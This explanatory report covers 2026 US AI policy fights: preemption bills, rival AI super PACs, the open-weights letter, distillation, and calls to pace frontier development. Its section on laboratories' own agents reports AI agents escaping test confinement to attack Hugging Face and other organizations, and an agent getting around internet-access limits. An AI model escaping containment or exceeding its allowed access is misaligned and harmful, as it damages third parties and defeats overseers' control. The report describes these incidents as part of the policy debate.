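Read literally, H.R. 9925 would override the mild transparency laws that states adopted after the defeat of SB 1047, because it blocks state rules about disclosure, audits and reports. It might still let states ban the release of dangerous models, which was the provision of SB 1047 that companies feared most, though a court might find that such a ban conflicts with the federal system in some other way. In Utah, the bill would override HB 286's requirements for safety plans and incident reports but probably not its protections for children and whistleblowers.

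Floor preemption would avoid most of these gaps, but it could be hard to apply. If a state required more frequent audits than the federal law but allowed more time to report incidents, someone would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause. Floor preemption would also give companies little of what they wanted, because the strict state laws they object to would remain in force. Butler argued at the December debate that a federal law matching the strongest state protections would provide consistency without broad preemption. That would give Schruers the harmonized national approach he said he wanted, but at a level of regulation that his members have opposed in the states.

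Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. At the debate on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Schruers expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive.

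## Election spending by both sides, August 2025 to November 2026

The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. The next month, several of the investors and executives who wanted a single national standard announced a fund to elect a Congress that would adopt one. A rival fund appeared that autumn, and Anthropic became its largest known donor. Both were networks of super PACs, and by late October 2026 they had reported about $59 million in direct spending on congressional candidates.

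### The model from cryptocurrency

The plan came from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz had helped to finance in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races that year. Separate affiliates supported Republicans and Democrats, so voters in one party didn't have to see that the group was also helping the other. The advertisements seldom dealt with cryptocurrency and instead focused on whatever might help or hurt a candidate. Fairshake also spent heavily against a few opponents, including $10 million against Katie Porter and $40 million to help unseat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee.

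A fund of this kind works mainly as a threat. Spending $10 million against each of the 435 members of the House would cost $4.35 billion, more than any industry would pay. But if a group spends $10 million against one well-known politician and has money left over, other politicians have a reason to avoid becoming the next target.

Fairshake's candidates won 52 of the 61 races in which it spent at least $100,000. This record probably overstates its power, since Brown was defending a seat in a state that Trump won easily. But the threat of such spending works if legislators believe it, and Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation said in early 2026 that members of both parties feared it would happen again. Fairshake also had two advantages that did not exist for AI: few voters had strong opinions about cryptocurrency, and nobody with comparable money opposed it.

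### Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with $100 million in pledges, mainly from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fortune (2025) reported that it would follow David Sacks's approach to regulation and support candidates of both parties. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) names two other early donors, Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir, and the venture capitalist Ron Conway.

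Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a Democrat who also worked for Fairshake, ran the network. Its affiliates were American Mission, which supported Republicans, and Think Big, which supported Democrats. A non-profit arm, Build American AI, did not have to name its donors. The network asked candidates to support a "national framework" for AI, which in practice meant preempting state laws. Its willingness to help Democrats annoyed the White House. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* quotes a person familiar with Trump's thinking who called it a "slap in the face".

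The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but its filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) show less. HR NEWS (2026) reports that the main committee received $50.3 million that year, about half of it from Andreessen and Horowitz, who founded an investment firm together. Brockman and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million, according to Gizmodo. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the committee received another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, which brought the two investors' share to about $50 million. The AI industry's main super PAC therefore got almost all its money from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans.

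Like Fairshake, the network usually advertised on subjects other than its own policy aims. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while another called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that the first television advertisement for Gober mentioned technology only as investment that would help to beat China. The advertisement did not say what its sponsors wanted Congress to do, so Gober's primary victory is not evidence that Texans favour preemption.

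The network also obscured where its money went. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big had put over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, 2026). By late October the amount routed through these companies had passed $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

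### Public First and Anthropic's $40 million

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. They copied that group's structure. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC supports both. A non-profit, Public First Action, raises much of the money and does not have to name its donors.

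Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the group would work for transparency rules, a strong federal framework, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules against biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would oppose preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. Carson similarly called preemption natural if Washington produced a comprehensive approach. The two networks therefore disagreed more about how strict a federal law would have to be than about whether it should ever replace state law.

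The February announcement mentioned no limit on how the group could use the money, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the recipient as a group backing congressional candidates. When it gave another $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) said that Public First Action could not use either donation to influence an election. The donations could still help candidates indirectly, because if Anthropic pays for the group's educational work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also gave $1 million personally.

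Anthropic says that effective regulation means more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should cover only the most powerful models. But it also had a commercial interest in the rules it supported, as it did in the disputes over SB 1047 and chip exports. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for caution may help it do so. Andreessen Horowitz had just as clear an interest in lighter rules.

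Public First concealed some of its spending too. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* reports that Public First Action gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a group that exists to elect Latinos. The Fund spent $1 million in a Colorado primary supporting Manny Rutinel, who had helped write the state's AI law, and $1 million against his opponent. The transfer was legal, and the Fund did not have to report it until after the vote, so Coloradans who saw the advertisements could not know that an AI safety group had paid for them.

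### Meta and Guardrails Alliance

Meta concentrated on the states, where most AI laws were being written. It committed $45 million to a super PAC called the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to another in California. It had spent little of this by 22 June 2026, when the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) put Meta's independent expenditures at $1.9 million.

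Democratic organizers founded Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 with support from technology workers. The group wanted strict safety rules and opposed candidates who took the industry's money. It had comparatively little money itself, with nearly $400,000 in hand in mid-July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI safety. In 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for the Manhattan House seat held by Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. Leading the Future made Bores its first target.

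Its opening advertisement, in December 2025, did mention AI. It accused Bores of empowering "dysfunctional bureaucrats" who would destroy jobs, and claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster, were backing him. Popular Information found the funding claim inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried had supported effective altruist groups before his arrest. Later messages attacked Bores over immigration because he had once worked at Palantir, which had contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Bores replied that he had left the company over that work, and that Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was a donor to Leading the Future.

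Before most of the money was spent, Governor Kathy Hochul had obtained amendments that weakened the RAISE Act and signed it, and Leading the Future supported the final law. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the network opposed Bores largely because he had wanted a stricter version. Defeating him could not change the New York law, but it could keep him out of Congress and discourage other legislators from writing similar bills.

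Think Big had spent $1.1 million against Bores by February and $5.7 million by 10 June, and its final total was about $8.2 million. Public First spent about $13.2 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million. Anthropic's employees had also given his campaign $168,500 by early 2026.

Bores lost on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, had 39.1%, Bores had 35%, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, had 11%.

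Leading the Future could claim a success, but its contribution is very uncertain. Lasher had the support of Hochul, Nadler and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and a super PAC that Bloomberg backed spent $10 million on him. Including Think Big's money, about $18 million went to opposing Bores or supporting Lasher, and $13 million to supporting Bores. The attacks may have helped Bores, because they let him campaign as the man the AI industry feared. The race was so close that either effect could have been larger than the margin.

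Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards, says it has raised $80 million, including $20 million in the last ten days of June. Its organizers credited a backlash against spending by pro-AI super PACs (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

The campaign also drew protests from OpenAI employees, which began before the vote. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to explain OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future. On 1 June OpenAI stated that Brockman had donated in a personal capacity and that the company did not direct the network. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* calls this incomplete, because Lehane had advised on the network's creation. In May, the head of Build American AI had also described OpenAI as one of his four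 funders. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. The head of Build American AI may have meant Brockman, OpenAI's president, in which case both statements could be roughly true. But people in the network evidently distinguished between Brockman and the company less carefully than OpenAI did.

By mid-July, seven OpenAI employees had given Guardrails Alliance more than $215,000 to counter Leading the Future, a network financed by OpenAI's president, Brockman (Fearn 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). In September, Brockman abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million, about a third of what the network's three super PACs had received by July. In an internal message quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, he wrote that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company"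 and had become a distraction. He said he had no plans to give more "at this time".

Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in mid-October. His spokesperson said he would not donate again, and Conway started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and the Democrats.

### The November results

After the primaries, both networks mostly avoided contested races. Sledge calculates that only 5% of their direct spending went to competitive general elections. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and reported having $34 million left. Sledge attributes this caution to public hostility towards AI. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the network preferred primaries because it thought it could do more there to make candidates known and shape their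 views on AI. That makes sense in safe seats, where the primary usually decides who goes to Congress. But it does not explain why the network had so much money left a week before the election, so Sledge is probably at least partly right.

Bloomberg reported, in an article republished by NDTV Profit, that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported had won, with two races still undecided, and that Public First's candidates had won 10 of 17 races. Public First's winners included Rutinel and Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047.

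Leading the Future did badly where its support was most likely to matter. Its largest failure was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. American Mission and Building the Future, a closely linked super PAC, spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* gives Graham's share of the vote as 46.5%. American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost.

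Carson said Graham's defeat showed that being "pro-data center" could not help a candidate. The defeat is weak evidence for that, because Republicans lost in many places that year. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe a national Democratic wave in which Sherrod Brown also won back a Senate seat in Ohio. They report that Brown used voters' unease about data centres against his opponent.

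Leading the Future's win rate was 85% and the other network's was 59%, but these rates don't establish which was more effective because they don't show how many candidates would have won anyway. Suppose a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 25% chance. It should expect about 41 victories out of 48 even if its money has no effect. Now suppose another group supports 17 candidates with even chances and raises each one's chance to 60%. It should expect about 10 victories instead of 8.5, so it has more influence than the first group despite its lower win rate.

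These probabilities are invented, but they reproduce the actual results closely. A proper estimate of the spending's effect would need each candidate's chances beforehand, including in the primary, and nobody has published one. Both networks also supported Kevin Hern, a Republican in Oklahoma, so each could count the same victory. Donating to a certain winner may make that politician more receptive to the donor later, but the number of winners doesn't measure that either.

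The polls show that AI was unpopular, but they don't show that many people voted on safety rules for frontier models. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation cites polling in which 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision, but that question combined two subjects, and many people oppose data centres because of their electricity bills. People also tend to call an issue important when a pollster asks about it by name. HR NEWS noted before the election that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes.

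### What the totals count

Press reports of the two networks' finances differ by tens of millions of dollars because they count different things. FEC records are most useful for tracking independent expenditures, which are money a group spends, without coordinating with a campaign, to urge people to vote for or against a federal candidate. They also list a super PAC's donors. Groups report spending on state candidates to state regulators, and a non-profit can often run advertisements about an issue without reporting them as election spending.

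| Total | What it counts | Relation to FEC records |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, $125 million, later $140 million | Money the network said it had raised | Higher, because it included promises |
| Leading the Future, $75.8 million | Receipts of its three super PACs by July 2026 | Taken from the records |
| Leading the Future, $34.8 million | Direct spending on congressional races to 26 October ($27.4 million in primaries, $7.4 million in the general election) | Taken from the records |
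| Leading the Future, at least $54 million | Bloomberg's total for the midterms | Higher, probably because it added late spending, state races and other costs |
| Public First, $80 million | Money the group said it had raised by 30 June | Nobody can confirm it, since the non-profit keeps its donors private |
| Public First, $24.4 million | Direct spending on congressional races to 26 October ($23.3 million in primaries, $1.1 million in the general election) | Taken from the records |
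| Public First, over $63 million | The group's own figure for its midterm spending | Higher, probably because it added grants to other groups and issue advertising |
| Both networks, $52.6 million | Spending in seats unlikely to change party, according to the New York Times | Overlaps heavily with the primary spending above |

The $75.8 million figure comes from the tracker Citation Needed. It is close to the sum of the $50.3 million that Leading the Future's main committee reported for 2025 and the $25 million it received in early 2026. The networks' direct spending was closer than their publicity suggested, and Public First spent more on Bores than Leading the Future did.

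Three weeks before Anthropic's second donation, Public First Action announced that it had raised $80 million. If that total was accurate and did not already include money Anthropic had promised, the group had raised at least $100 million by late July, roughly 40% of it from Anthropic. In September, Scripps News still reported the total as $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

Reported totals for individual races also vary. Bloomberg says Public First spent $15 million on Bores, about $2 million more than the FEC records show. Reported support for Graham ranges from over $2 million, counting American Mission alone, to $4.8 million, counting both committees.

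### Whether the threat worked

A successful threat leaves little evidence because its main effect is to keep legislators from introducing bills. The best available test is how legislators, especially the network's own candidates, acted after seeing what had happened to Bores.

Byron Donalds, a Republican, was elected governor of Florida after Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting him, but he came out in favour of state AI regulations that its donors opposed. After his election, McAdams, one of the main Democratic beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails" and said that AI could cure cancer but could also "destroy our kids". The network also spent about $259,000 supporting Jay Obernolte, whose FRONTIER Act combines the preemption it wanted with large fines for developers that break the act's safety rules.

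Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 of support, came closer to saying what the donors had hoped for. He said that he had concerns about AI but that federal legislation should preserve American innovation and competitiveness. It isn't clear that the money changed his mind, since the network presumably chose candidates who already agreed with it.

Accepting the network's help also became risky, at least for Democrats. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* organized more than 50 groups to ask politicians to refuse the network's money, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, urged all Democrats to refuse it. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, argued after the election that members of Congress would fear voters more than pro-AI spending. He favours regulation, so he had reason to say this, but Donalds's decision fits his argument.

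The attack on Bores therefore probably failed as a public warning. It may have made some legislators more careful in private, particularly those with less funding than Bores. But it also drew donors to the other side, lost the network two of its own donors, and gave politicians an opponent that was popular to run against.

The network may still be able to block legislation, which is easier than passing it. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation could not pass the Senate without 60 votes. Preemption normally needs 60 votes too, and if neither side can get them, the state laws stay in force.

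## The open-weights letter and the divisions among companies, July to November 2026

In July 2026 a dispute about Chinese models divided the AI companies along different lines from the election campaign. On 24 July, Andreessen Horowitz and 24 other organizations published a letter defending open-weight models. OpenAI was not among them, although its president and Andreessen Horowitz were financing the same super PAC. OpenAI signed within days, and Anthropic was the only leading American developer that did not sign.

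### Kimi K3 and distillation

The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July. Tunguz, a venture investor, puts its size at 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times that of DeepSeek's V3. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) says only that it approaches the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

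Officials suspected Moonshot of taking a short cut called distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model (the "teacher"), collects the answers, and fine-tunes its own model (the "student") until it answers in a similar way. Suppose a company collects a million answers of 2,000 tokens each. Fine-tuning a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters on those 2 billion tokens takes

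6 × 37 billion × 2 billion ≈ 4.4 × 10^20 operations,

less than a seven-thousandth of V3's original training. If the teacher's developer charged $20 per million tokens, the answers would cost $40,000. The company must already have a capable model to fine-tune, and copying answers is a poor way to overtake the teacher, but it is a cheap way to catch up. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. They object when a competitor does it to them in breach of their terms of service.

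The administration had been preparing to act on this for months. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign companies in an April memo of exploiting American models. On 22 July Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable and trained K3 on servers with Nvidia chips that American rules barred it from having. Moonshot had not responded when The Next Web reported the allegations. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the United States could impose sanctions on companies that stole its intellectual property.

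Reports then suggested that the government might ban Chinese models altogether. A White House official called this "baseless speculation" and said that nobody had seriously discussed a blanket ban. If that is true, the letters that followed opposed a policy that was never likely, and the lack of a ban is poor evidence that the letters had influence.

### The start-ups' letter

On 22 July, nearly 200 companies, including Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, wrote to Trump, Kratsios and the commerce secretary through a new group, the Little Tech Association. The group's name uses Andreessen Horowitz's term for start-ups. The companies asked for narrow safeguards against specific security risks and warned that a broad ban would give the market to Anthropic and OpenAI.

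The founders involved had a commercial interest because they build products on models that are free to download. One of them, Suhail Doshi, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" under a ban. He probably exaggerated, since American and European developers also publish models, but switching would have taken time, and the best free models that summer were Chinese.

The Next Web calls the letter the first time Silicon Valley's small companies had organized against its giants. More than 100 founders had joined Y Combinator in opposing SB 1047 in 2024, but Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed that bill too.

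### What the companies signed on 24 July

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the main letter in his first ever post on X. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists the 25 original signatories:

- Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell Technologies, Palantir, CrowdStrike, ServiceNow and Box.
- Developers and hosts of AI models and tools, including Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face, Perplexity, Replit and Arena.
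- Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator and the American Innovators Network.
- The non-profits Mozilla and the Linux Foundation.
- Telnyx, a communications company, and Mariana Minerals.

The signatories mostly repeat what academics and open-source groups had argued since 2023, that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give users more control. They admit that publication is irreversible and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibition because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because closed models can also fail, in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, to invest in shared data and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". On distillation, they want the law to punish unlawful copying without restricting the technique.

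The claim about defenders is the weakest part of the letter. The signatories rely on the comparison with open-source software, which Seger and colleagues had already criticized because developers can patch a program more completely than they can fix a model.

The number of signatories grew quickly, which explains why some press reports contradict each other. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent at first. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories on the same day, including OpenAI. PPC Land counted 77 by 27 July, and the total had passed 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google, Amazon and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, had signed by then.

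Nearly every company that signed the letter either buys AI models or sells something that people need to run them. Among the sellers, Nvidia has the clearest interest. Storing K3's 2.8 trillion parameters at half a byte each takes 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes, so most organizations that download such a model have to buy or rent a server full of chips to run it. If only a few closed developers survived, Nvidia would depend on a few powerful customers, some of whom design their own chips. Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Mistral, another signatory, as well as in OpenAI.

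OpenAI's signature is harder to interpret. The company sells access to closed models and, according to Fortune (2026), had warned Washington about strong Chinese open models. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that having more models was good, but Fortune (2026) notes that he did not directly oppose a ban. Signing required little of OpenAI, since the letter commits nobody to publishing anything, while not signing would have associated the company with a ban that most of its customers disliked.

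### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei answered the letter on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government, above all China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. That government could train such a model in secret, so it hardly matters whether Chinese companies publish their other models. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and AI that its developers cannot control. He thinks open models may be more dangerous in these respects, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them, but he points out that forbidding American businesses to use them would not stop criminals. This is a convincing argument against the ban that officials were reportedly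 considering. Making it also went against Anthropic's immediate commercial interest, since the ban would have removed some of its cheapest competitors.

Amodei proposed three other measures that could each benefit Anthropic. Stricter controls on chip exports would slow its Chinese rivals. A crackdown on large-scale distillation would protect answers that are expensive for Anthropic to produce. Mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, would cost Anthropic less than they would cost a developer with no testing staff. However, Amodei would exempt the less capable models that start-ups and universities make.

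His disagreement with the signatories was narrower than the accusations against him suggested. He agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control, and that the law should deal with distillation in a targeted way. He rejected their assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that someone might use a capable model to make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even with enormous effort.

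The two sides' real disagreement is over the proposal for mandatory tests. If a closed model does badly in a test, its developer can add filters, watch for abuse or limit who may use it. The developer of an open model can only retrain it or keep the weights private. The same test result could therefore stop a developer from publishing a model's weights but still allow it to sell the model as a closed product. Amodei's rule might effectively ban the most capable open models, although he did not ask for a ban on open models as a category. Whether that restriction is justified depends on whether those models really can help someone start a pandemic.

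He also conceded that testing would work only if it were global and included China. He thinks this is possible for biological weapons because China also has reason to fear them. Without an agreement, the United States might keep an American model private while people downloaded an equally capable Chinese one.

Anthropic's warnings had already harmed its own business. In June, Washington barred foreign nationals from using the company's newest models, Mythos and Fable. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) describes critics who blamed Anthropic for helping to cause the ban. The episode makes it less likely that the warnings were simply a commercial tactic, or at least suggests that the tactic was ineffective.

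### How far open models trail

Amodei wanted tests to settle the question of risk, and some evidence was available by then. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Roughly, its statistical model gives each AI model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and chooses values that best fit the formula

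score ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%, which allows comparisons between models that took different tests. But a single number can hide large differences between skills. Developers can also train their models to do well on public benchmarks, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on one unusual test, which involved reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture.

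Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability, which is closer to the danger in dispute. According to The Decoder, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on both specific tasks and simulated networks. Two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them.

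| Estimate | What the tests covered | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many benchmarks combined | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

Epoch found that the general gap had widened slightly, and AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed. Both findings can be right, but each estimate depends on a few leading models, so one strong release could change it by months. AISI did not tune its tests to suit the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also counts from the release of a closed model, which leaves out the time when only the developer has that model.

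Both estimates predate K3. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs programs inside Chrome. The Decoder reports that K3 did better than any earlier open model but remained far behind the leading American ones, although it had rivalled them at ordinary programming. It also did not refuse to help with attacks. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the uneven results. One plausible reason is that closed models often refuse to write attacks, so a model trained on their output has few good examples to learn from.

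NTIA's 2024 policy of watching closed models depends on these gaps for warning time. If a closed model with a dangerous new skill came out in January, defenders could expect an open equivalent between May and August. That may be enough time to repair the most important software, but it is far too little to develop and distribute a vaccine. The measurements do not directly cover biology, Amodei's greatest concern.

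### When the laboratories' own agents broke in

On 21 July, three days before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face earlier that month. During a test of their hacking ability, the agents had escaped the environment meant to confine them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during badly configured tests. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that a Meta model then hacked another company, days before Zuckerberg published the essay.

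Until then, people arguing about open weights had mostly discussed what criminals might do with a published model. Kapoor and colleagues had deliberately left the risk of AI escaping human control out of their framework. That omission became harder to defend once agents broke into other companies' systems without anyone asking them to.

Both sides could use the incidents in their arguments. Supporters of openness pointed out that closed developers had failed to control their own models, and they also had a good example of open models helping defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, Hugging Face then contained the attack quickly with the open model GLM-5.2.

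This supports the signatories' claim about defenders, but it is one case, and Anthropic could have solved the same problem by giving trusted security teams a less restricted model. Attackers can also download GLM-5.2. Supporters of testing could reply that OpenAI was able to stop its agents. If a published model behaved the same way, nobody could stop every copy. The incidents therefore strengthened the case for testing both open and closed models before release much more than the case for either kind of model.

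Politicians were more concerned about China. On 30 July, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, urged the Commerce Department to counter American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models (*Cotton to Lutnick*, 2026). In August, senators wrote to the administration that its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" was itself pushing customers towards Chinese open models.

### Zuckerberg's balance of power

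In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August, Mark Zuckerberg argues that the greatest danger is one person, company or government controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). He reasons that people want incompatible things, so no single system can be benevolent to all of them. In his view, safety has to come from a balance of power, in which many people have capable AI and check one another. He gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer, arguing that if only one person had one, that person would win in court even when wrong, whereas justice would improve if everyone had one.

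The example works because a trial is a contest between two sides under rules, with a judge. Software security is somewhat similar, since defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws. A biological attack is different, because the victims cannot cancel it out by having equally good AI. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and that society should adjust if harmful examples begin to appear. Since nobody can withdraw published weights, the adjustment would have to be vaccines, controls on materials and other defences, some of which he proposes.

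Zuckerberg's argument about control over AI has a similar weakness. He argues that billions of people will adopt personal AI agents only if they trust them, so widespread adoption would mean that developers had solved alignment. But people can trust a product that harms someone else, or one that has not failed yet. The founders of e/acc made the same mistake when they relied on customers to reject dangerous systems. Zuckerberg is more persuasive when he warns about laboratories that keep their most powerful models to themselves, because outsiders then cannot check what those models do.

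Zuckerberg agrees with Amodei about keeping chip controls but disagrees with him about distillation, defending the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 went against this principle by barring people from using the model's output to train other language models. Zuckerberg also opposes any policy that delays American releases, even by a month. He proposes instead that laboratories give the government partly trained versions of new models, along with engineers who could help repair critical systems. This would give defenders a useful head start, but his proposal would not give the government power to stop a release.

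Zuckerberg promises that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This is a real constraint on paper, but he acknowledges that Meta is a founder-controlled company, so he has great influence over the choice of those directors, who have included Marc Andreessen.

Meta still made its money from advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter, and PPC Land notes that the essay never mentions advertising. A free AI agent that knows its user's health, family and plans could be very valuable to such a company, even with the private mode Zuckerberg promises. He had also been less committed to openness than the essay implies. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* describes him preparing for a future in which Meta's most advanced models might stay closed. Meta released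 the weights of Muse Glimmer with the essay, and Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that the company promised to publish a version of the more important Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

Amodei responded on X on 15 August. According to Fortune (2026), he called the choice between regulating AI and distributing it widely a false one, and admitted that the industry had a problem with public trust.

### Calls to slow down

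Employees of AI companies had published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that summer. Willison (2026) discusses it alongside the open-weights letter in *Open letters about AI development*. On 12 September Amodei took up the employees' theme in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first of these.

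Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". In 2023 no leading laboratory had paused when asked to, so agreement between these rivals was new. But admitting evaluators does not by itself slow development, and nobody had agreed on a pace. OpenAI alone took the month's most concrete step to slow down, pausing training of its most capable models in late September after an agent got around limits on its internet access.

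Coordination would also tend to preserve the companies' current ranking, which benefits the leaders. Meta was behind, and on 15 September Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, noting that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. That example shows that a company can delay a release voluntarily, but not that its competitors will do the same when a delay is expensive.

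Trump said in mid-September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and later that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". But on 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits.

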